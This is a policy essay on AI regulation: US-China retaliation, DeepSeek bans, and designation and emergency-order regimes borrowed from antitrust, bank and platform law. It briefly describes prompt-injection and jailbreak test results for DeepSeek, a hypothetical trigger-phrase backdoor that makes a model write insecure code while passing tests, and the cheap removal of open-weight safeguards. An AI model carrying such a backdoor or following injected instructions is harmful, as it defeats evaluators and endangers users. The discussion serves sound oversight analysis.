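On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced much larger tariffs, China put 11 American companies on a restricted list and introduced its first rare-earth controls. It cited the companies' military cooperation with Taiwan, but the timing suggests it was responding to the tariffs. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that Beijing has again suspended the 11 listings, in line with trade talks held in September 2026. Chinese firms may apply for permission to deal with the listed companies.

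### More retaliation, or a closer match?

The record supports the claim that measures that name specific firms draw more closely matched retaliation. The best example is China's restriction of Micron after the United States restricted YMTC, and in October 2025 China also copied the American ownership formula. But the record doesn't show that naming firms draws more retaliation overall. China also responded to general chip rules with mineral controls, which it applied to every country, hurting US allies as well.

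The strength of a government's response seems to depend more on how much a measure hurts than on whether it names specific firms. The Affiliates Rule threatened thousands of Chinese companies and drew the strongest response in the table. Smaller named actions have often drawn only protests, as the AI cases below show. Half a dozen pairs are too few to settle the question, especially since two of them combine named targets with general limits.

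Time is another confounder. China built up its legal powers over the same years, so it would probably have retaliated more forcefully in 2025 than in 2019 whatever form the American measures took. In October 2025 both sides were also seeking leverage before the Busan meeting. That month China's commerce ministry complained about new American fees on Chinese ships as well as the Affiliates Rule.

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced its general rule on remote access to chips. On 23 November, under the same truce, it listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms, including a subsidiary of Alibaba. China still extended its suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November. None of the seven listed firms is in mainland China, which may have made the listing easier to tolerate, but the truce seems to have mattered more than the form of either measure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause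 on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that the governments formalised the extension before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

Fear of retaliation may also have restrained the United States. BIS listed nobody for about a year after Busan, which suggests that China's response to the Affiliates Rule discouraged new listings as well as leading to the rule's suspension. A government that wants to name dangerous foreign developers may therefore face objections from its own trade negotiators.

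### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of its R1 model's release in January 2025. Virginia became the third American state to act, after Texas and New York, when it barred its agencies' employees and contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) explains. Virginia also blocked the service on state wireless networks. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

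The largest American ban is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order dated 24 July 2026, which told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its models, and to remove those they already had. DHS relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the same law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. The order does not restrict private businesses or individuals. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) notes that the department published the order only in October. Xi had visited the United States in between, which may be a coincidence.

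Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) sets out several reasons DHS gave for the order. DeepSeek's own service stores data in China, where the authorities have broad access to private companies' systems, and security researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. Neither problem affects an American company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers. For products that run this way, DHS argues that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a reason to test them.

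Members of Congress want to go further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their main precedent is Huawei and ZTE equipment. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products.

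*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Because this proposal names a country instead of a firm, it would treat DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors alike. No Chinese firm would gain from another's exclusion, but China would have the same complaint about discrimination.

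### What China has done about AI measures

So far China has mostly complained. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, of large-scale distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

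The next month, the United States took two actions against named Chinese targets within about a day of each other. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment funds connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Then DHS published its DeepSeek order. The ministry called the U.S. restrictions on Chinese AI "discriminatory" and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), but it announced no specific countermeasure. Neither U.S. action was formally based on distillation, so the ministry could refrain from countermeasures without breaking its September promise.

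It also had diplomatic reasons to hold back. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during Xi's visit in September, planned another for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

China would also struggle to find a matching target in AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China and so have little business there to lose. It could instead restrict an American chipmaker, bring back mineral controls, or limit exports of its own models. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such limits would hurt American start-ups that rely on Chinese models, though China could not recall weights already downloaded.

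### A security test instead of a name

If the United States barred federal agencies from using any model, foreign or American, that failed a published security test, DeepSeek's models might well fail. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

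China would find it harder to call a rule based on model testing discriminatory. China requires security assessments of its own public AI services, so it could hardly object to testing in principle, and a Chinese developer could return to the market by fixing its model. It is less certain that Beijing would respond more mildly. The best evidence comes from earlier decisions about 5G phone networks.

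In October 2020 Sweden barred Huawei and ZTE by name from its new 5G networks. That December Finland passed a law that named no supplier but let officials remove equipment from the critical parts of a network on security grounds. In a large Chinese 5G tender in July 2021, Sweden's Ericsson won about 2 percent of the work, down from about 11 percent a year earlier. Finland's Nokia, which had won nothing the year before, got about 4 percent. This fits well with the theory that naming a firm provokes more retaliation, but it is only one tender, and Finland had not used its law to exclude Huawei.

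A government may object to a restriction on its firms even if the restriction doesn't name them. In 2018 Australia excluded from its 5G networks any supplier likely to take foreign government orders that conflicted with Australian law, which was widely understood to mean Huawei and ZTE. In 2020 the Chinese embassy included the exclusion of both companies in a list of 14 grievances that it gave to Australian journalists. China will probably also judge a security test for AI models by which models fail it, so the test would be more convincing if some American models failed too.

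One of the House committees' findings is that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is a serious argument against relying on tests. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a particular phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would pass it. If such hidden behaviour is the main danger, the developer's identity is relevant evidence, and a ban based on origin is easier to justify.

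Other parts of the committees' case also apply to American models. The committees complain that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A neutral rule against removable safeguards would probably also cover the American open-weight models that the committees want to promote, and a government that exempted those models would again be choosing models by nationality.

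### Allies and the June order

The June 2026 order against Anthropic named an American company, so China had no national champion to defend. Abroad, the order hurt friendly countries, whose citizens and companies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight. I found no allied government that retaliated. They had little reason to, since the controls lasted 18 days and the target was American. Instead, the order strengthened the case for depending less on American developers.

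*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places the order alongside two such efforts. The European Commission had just announced a package to build up European AI tools and computing, and a group of companies including BAE Systems had announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Projects of this size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the order can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a vivid example. Reddy similarly told Indian readers in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American oversight now adds uncertainty about who will have access to the best models.

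European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France days after the order. According to RUSI, they did not discuss it, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. They could do little about a private letter between an American department and an American company. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

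RUSI also warns that countries outside the United States may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to worry about Washington cutting off its access, but it takes on the security risks that worry the House committees. American officials could therefore be urging allies to avoid Chinese models shortly after giving them a reason to want one.

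Safety testing may have suffered too. Chen and Li cite a September *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release. Some British officials reportedly feared that American companies were going along with their government's protectionism. The report doesn't establish that the June order led to Anthropic's refusal. If developers become reluctant to share unreleased models with foreign governments, officials will lose some of the best independent evidence about which models are dangerous.

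Most of this harm came from the order's scope, which covered every foreign person in every country, rather than from its naming of Anthropic. A general capability threshold with the same scope would also have cut off allied users from OpenAI's comparable models. Commerce could have reduced the damage by exempting users in allied countries, as it has often done in its chip rules, or by giving them a few weeks' notice. Exempting allies would not have brought Fable 5 back for everyone, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, but it could have let the company keep serving foreign businesses it had already vetted.

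## General standards applied firm by firm: antitrust, banks and platforms

There is an option between a private letter to one company and a threshold that applies to everyone automatically, and it is used in antitrust, banking and platform law. Legislators publish a general standard, and officials then decide whether a particular firm meets it and give their reasons. Officials still name the firm, but it can read the standard beforehand and dispute the decision afterwards.

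A simple *screen* first narrows the field to a few candidates. Officials then notify a candidate, show it the evidence and hear its reply before they publish a decision that imposes duties on it. A court can review the decision, and the firm can leave the regime when it no longer meets the standard. The table compares four systems of this kind. The bank column describes the rules in force from 2013 to 2014, when officials used the power.

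| Step | US antitrust | US financial stability council | EU Digital Markets Act | EU AI Act, single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Complaints and investigation | $50 billion in assets and one other measure | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | An expert alert, or the Commission's own review |
| Decision | A judge, after a trial or settlement | Two-thirds of the council, including the Treasury secretary | European Commission | European Commission |
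| Duties | Written for the defendant | Supervision by the Federal Reserve | The same list for every covered service | The same as for models above the compute line |
| Review | Appeal | Federal court | EU courts | EU courts |
| Exit | Usually an expiry date | Yearly reassessment | Reassessment every three years, or on request | Request after six months, with new reasons |

### From a general prohibition to one company's remedy

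Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids anyone to monopolise a part of trade, but being large is legal. The government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by shutting out rivals, not just by selling a better product. If the government succeeds, the judge writes a remedy for that company alone.

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran nearly all American long-distance telephone service and most local service. Bell bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and the government wanted to separate the two. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, supported the company, and in January 1956 the case ended in a consent decree that let Bell keep Western Electric. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of businesses other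 than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how other inventors used the 7,820 Bell patents covered by the decree, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. They compared each one with other companies' patents that were issued in the same year, in the same technical field, and had as many citations before the lawsuit. In the five years after the decree, later patents cited the Bell patents about 17 percent more often than the comparison patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

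They found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell still bought from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a free licence had nobody to sell to. *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by about a fifth after a second lawsuit led to the company's break-up in 1984. The comparison suggests that a remedy has to match the harm that justified it. It is not conclusive, because the 1956 decree also kept Bell out of other industries, which may have encouraged newcomers there as much as the free patents did.

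A safety regulator should be wary of copying the 1956 decree. Its free licensing worked by helping followers catch up, which is what an antitrust court wants. But in the race models, a shorter lead makes developers less careful. The licensed methods might also be dangerous themselves.

The evidence on Microsoft is less clear. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in May 1998 for defending its Windows monopoly against Netscape, whose web browser threatened to make the operating system matter less. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law but overturned the break-up order. A settlement that took effect in November 2002 barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing rival software and required it to disclose the technical information that rivals' programs needed to work with Windows.

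Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, described the duty to license Microsoft's communications protocols as by far the hardest part of the decree to carry out. Microsoft was so late with the documentation that the judge extended the decree's expiry from 2007 to 2011. By then Internet Explorer's share of browser users had fallen from more than 90 percent to about half. But Firefox and Chrome were also good products, so we cannot tell how much of the decline the decree caused.

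The lawsuit may have mattered more than the remedy. In 2019 Bill Gates said that it had distracted him at a critical time, and that Windows would otherwise have become the leading phone operating system. His claim is plausible, though he has reasons to blame the lawsuit for a missed market. If he is right, the years of investigation helped competitors regardless of the final terms.

*Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai, Jeffers and colleagues, 2023) covers the 3,055 antitrust suits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. It compares an industry in the states where the department sued with the same industry in other states. Employment rose by 5.4 percent and business creation by 4.1 percent where the department sued, and the gains lasted. Because the comparison covers industries that sell locally, it is better evidence that enforcement helps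 local markets than that it would help a global one such as AI.

### Complaints as evidence and as a tactic

Antitrust authorities depend on complaints from competitors, who know the market and suffer the harm. Netscape and others complained about Microsoft for years, and Microsoft later complained about Google.

Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, told the European Commission that Google's search engine demoted such sites and favoured Google's own shopping service. Ciao, a shopping site that Microsoft owned, also complained early. The Commission opened its case in November 2010, and Microsoft filed its own formal complaint in 2011. In April 2016 Microsoft and Google agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other worldwide.

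That agreement makes it hard to see Microsoft's complaint as only a service to the public, since the company could trade it. But the Commission carried on, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion over the shopping service. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, so the complaint was largely correct in substance.

The Commission could continue because its case rested on evidence it had gathered and tested itself. Google saw that evidence and could contest the conclusion in court twice. By contrast, outsiders still can't tell how much the June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on Amazon's warning, because Commerce published no findings.

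### Banks that are not banks

The insurer American International Group (AIG) needed a government rescue in 2008. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that supervised the whole group, mainly regulated savings banks and had authority over AIG only because AIG owned one. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council may place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability.

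In 2012 the council published a screen for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Companies that met these thresholds went through two rounds of closer analysis. The council then had to send the company a proposed decision with reasons, offer a hearing and vote again. A designated company could sue within 30 days, and the council had to reconsider its status every year.

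The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013, Prudential that September, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in its favour in March 2016 because the council had broken its published guidance. The guidance said the council would assess how likely a company was to get into distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed distress and considered only the consequences. Collyer also faulted the council for ignoring what designation would cost the company.

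That ruling shows why a published method is useful. Collyer could compare what the council did with what it had promised to do, which judges are good at, without deciding whether a giant insurer could bring down the economy. The drawback was that one weak analysis freed a company from supervision it may well have deserved. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal under the next administration.

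GE Capital instead sought to end its designation by shrinking. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. Within about a year, GE Capital's assets were less than half what they had been when the designation process began, and it relied much less on short-term borrowing, which can disappear in a panic. The council released it in June 2016 and published its reasons.

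GE Capital restructured to escape a rule, which could be called avoidance, but it did so by getting rid of the features that the council had said worried it. A lender that no longer needs to refinance its debts every month is less likely to collapse, whereas French firms that stop hiring at 49 employees don't become safer workplaces. Whether the restructuring counts as a success depends on whether the danger disappeared or only changed owners. GE Capital's online deposits went to Goldman Sachs, which the Federal Reserve already supervised. Much of its property portfolio went to the investment firm Blackstone, which the Federal Reserve did not supervise, although a piece of a lender is less dangerous to the system than the whole.

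Supervision was probably not the only reason for the sale. General Electric's shareholders had disliked the finance arm since the crisis, and its chief executive said that lenders of this kind struggled to earn good returns. In January 2016, before it won in court, MetLife also announced a spin-off of much of its American retail business, and its chief executive partly blamed regulation.

A similar question would arise if an AI developer left a regime. If it left by halting research on its most dangerous models, that would be a success by the regulator's standard. If it left by selling the research team to a company the regime didn't cover, the danger would have moved, and officials would need to start again with the buyer.

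The other two companies left under the first Trump administration, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. Prudential had not shrunk as GE Capital had, but the council's new majority reviewed the evidence and concluded that the company's distress would not threaten the country. Requiring officials to give reasons therefore forces them to explain a change of mind, but it does not take politics out of the decision.

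The council has since changed its method as well. In December 2019 it adopted guidance that required it to look first at risky activities across the industry, and to designate a firm only as a last resort, after estimating how likely distress was and whether the benefits exceeded the costs. In November 2023, under President Biden, it dropped those requirements. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the council would pay more attention to economic growth and to the burden of regulation. A designation power that requires a new vote for each firm can fall out of use without being repealed, and the council has not designated any company under this one since MetLife.

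A fixed threshold, by contrast, can miss risky firms that fall below it. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion when it failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the failure partly on the lighter rules, and also on its supervisors' slowness and the bank's managers.

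### Platforms and the burden of proof

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which began to apply in May 2023, puts more of the work on the company. It covers *gatekeepers*, firms that control an important route between businesses and their customers, such as an app store or a search engine. The Commission presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it passes three numerical tests:

- The firm had at least €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
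- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year.
- It has had that many users in each of the past three years.

A firm that meets these tests must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission has 45 working days to designate it. Six months after designation, the firm must comply with a standard list of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above competitors', and it must let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

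A firm that meets the numerical thresholds may still argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. Microsoft did so for its search engine, Bing, which had enough users to qualify. After a five-month investigation, the Commission agreed in February 2024, mainly because people used Bing much less than Google.

ByteDance made a similar argument for TikTok. It said that its market value came mostly from China, that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Facebook and Instagram, and that TikTok's users also used other platforms. The EU's General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024, about eight months after ByteDance sued. The judges considered ByteDance's worldwide value a fair sign of the money behind TikTok. They also noted that TikTok had grown in a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, and that young users spent a great deal of time on it.

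Bing and TikTok were both smaller than the leaders in their markets, but Bing had been far behind Google for more than a decade, while TikTok was catching up. A regulator of AI would face the same distinction when assessing the second-placed developer, and the ByteDance ruling is a reason to consider whether that developer is catching up as well as how far behind it is.

The Digital Markets Act's thresholds still drew suspicion that they were aimed at American companies. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told the *Financial Times* that it should concentrate on the biggest American companies, and that legislators shouldn't add a European one just to please President Biden. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American, and the sixth was ByteDance. But in May 2024 the Commission designated Booking, the Dutch travel site, after it crossed the thresholds,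 which it couldn't have done under a law that named only the American companies.

The Commission can also designate a platform that falls below the numerical thresholds. It designated Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024 although it had too few end users, because it had eleven times the required number of business users and customers found it hard to switch. Such a reserve power stops a firm from avoiding designation by staying just under a threshold, but the Commission has to prove its case and can't rely on a presumption.

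### Designating a single AI model

The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold and gives the Commission a similar reserve power. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model as capable or as influential as those above it. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists.

An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the model's size, training data and compute, types of input and output, test results (including for autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks), and reach. The Commission presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 businesses registered in the EU use the model. These criteria could cover a small reasoning model such as o3-mini, which the American compute thresholds would probably miss.

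A designated model carries the same duties as one above the threshold. The developer can challenge the designation in court, and after six months it can ask the Commission to reconsider if it offers new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission may ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

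The criteria are broad, and the Act doesn't say how to weigh them. An official could probably use them to justify singling out a disliked developer. He would still have to explain why he had passed over a rival with similar scores, in a decision that the rival, the developer and a court could read. That requirement constrains officials, though less than a numerical test would.

### Three American bills

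Congress is considering its own version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
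| Covered | Frontier models, which the July text defined as those above 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval before release | Yes |
| Who may block a model | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |
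| On what showing | That the model is dangerous | None, since the developer must first win approval | Unacceptable danger |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted compute much as California does. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the count included the first training run and any later substantial modification, and the bill covered any company that had begun such a run. It put extra duties on a "very large frontier developer", and a licensed outside organisation would assess that developer's safety framework and governance.

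*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, also closes one of the accounting gaps in Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. Its definition of AI development spending includes money spent on training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company books it as an expense or spreads it over several years. A company that buys its own chips therefore couldn't lower its figure just by choosing a different accounting method.

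Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explained that the July bill would let the secretary suspend a model's development or deployment and would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill, like the other two, no longer overrides stronger state laws.

In a November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, partly because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit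 how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Other drafts take a similar approach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft by Senate negotiators that would create a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care, and would override state AI laws. Under the leaked Anthropic draft, the government would have had to meet a much stricter test, convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

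### Which bill is hardest to abuse?

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model can't go on sale without approval, so an official who dislikes a developer can hurt it by not acting on its application, without writing a decision that a court could review. Under a power to block, the model can be sold unless an official acts, and he has to do so openly. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which would be an improvement if it replaced the secret framework with a published test, but would still let officials hurt a developer through delay.

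A deadline could largely fix the problem of delay. American merger law usually gives the authorities 30 days to ask for more information, and if they don't, the companies may go ahead. Congress could require the regulator to approve or refuse a model within a fixed period and give reasons for a refusal. Automatic approval after the deadline is riskier for AI models than for most mergers, because an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through. Instead, if the regulator misses the deadline, the developer could ask a judge to order a decision.

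The SAFE AI Act gives the commerce secretary more to decide. Letting government evaluators work inside every covered company would produce comparable evidence about rivals, which officials lacked in June. But the secretary would also set the standards, judge whether a model was unacceptably dangerous and sign the order. The financial stability council, whose members come from several agencies, needed a two-thirds vote to designate one firm. A similar voting rule for AI would have stopped Commerce from acting alone in June.

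Independent testers, as in the other two bills, make it harder for an official to dictate the result. But a tester that depends on developers for work may go easy on them, and under the July FRONTIER Act the government would license the testers, so it could pressure them too. The option hardest to manipulate is probably testing by outsiders who report to officials, with those officials required to publish their reasons and treat similar results alike.

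Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" are judgments rather than measurements. It makes the same objection to a similar emergency shutdown power that California's governor proposed in November. The objection is fair, but the phrase is hard to avoid altogether because nobody can list every way a model might become dangerous. Legislators could require officials to publish examples, such as a model that attacks real networks without instructions, and to say in each order which example the case resembles.

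### The cost of delay

Antitrust cases can take years. The Bell case lasted seven years, and Microsoft's remedy took effect four and a half years after the lawsuit began. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 500-fold in four and a half years. The government filed its search case against Google in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. By then generative AI had changed the market so much that he extended the limits on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini assistant, which didn't exist when the case began.

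Designation is faster because officials apply a published standard instead of proving a violation. The six gatekeepers had to comply with the Digital Markets Act about ten months after it began to apply. At that growth rate, compute would roughly triple in the meantime. Ten months may be quick enough for rules on testing and reporting, but not for dealing with a model that is already helping criminals.

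Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, though the secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. None of the three bills is close to taking effect, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The White House has moved faster, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

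### Emergency orders that expire

An emergency power lets officials act while they go through the slower steps, but they may find the emergency order convenient and never take those steps. Several American laws address this risk by putting an end date on the order.

A federal judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length unless the other side agrees to more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can stop trading in one company's shares without notice for up to ten business days. In the 1970s it used successive orders to suspend trading in a Canadian mining company for more than a year. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC couldn't keep renewing the suspension on the same facts.

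At Commerce, BIS can issue a *temporary denial order*, without a hearing, to prevent an imminent violation of export law. The order normally lasts up to 180 days, but BIS can renew it repeatedly and has kept one in place against the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008. An expiry date does little to limit an order that officials can extend themselves. The June letter to Anthropic had no end date, and a temporary denial order would have been the wrong tool because nobody suspected the company of a violation.

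A law for AI models could combine the best features of antitrust, banking and platform law with neutral tests of rival models, which officials need to judge a competitor's complaint. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop offering a model for 14 days while the tests ran, after giving the developer written reasons and the evidence, with secret details removed. The secretary could extend the order once, for another 14 days. After that, only a judge could extend it, based on new evidence or completed tests. Any extension would have to cover every model that had failed the tests.

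An order on these terms, issued on 12 June, would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 would have come back four days before Commerce released it, unless Lutnick had extended the order, which he might reasonably have done while Anthropic finished its new classifier. The result for customers would have been much the same, but Anthropic could have given them a date, and Commerce would have had to test GPT-5.5 or explain why it hadn't.

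An expiry date would also reduce the incentive to hide capabilities. In the worked example about concealment, a developer kept quiet because a restriction on it alone would cost it 1,000. If that loss built up evenly over a year, a two-week restriction would cost about 40. This is less than the 50 that the developer gains from being open, so it would be open even if it were sure that an order would follow. In practice the loss wouldn't build up evenly, because customers may leave on the first day and not return, but they have much less reason to leave over a short interruption with a known end date.

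Expiry works less well for models with downloadable weights. If an order against a hosted model lapses too early, officials can issue another one when new evidence appears. If an order against publishing weights lapses for even a day, the developer can publish them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A law could let such an order continue until a judge has ruled on the test results, while requiring the judge to rule by a fixed date. Court delays would then fall on the developer, which is a real burden for companies that give their models away and have little money for lawyers.
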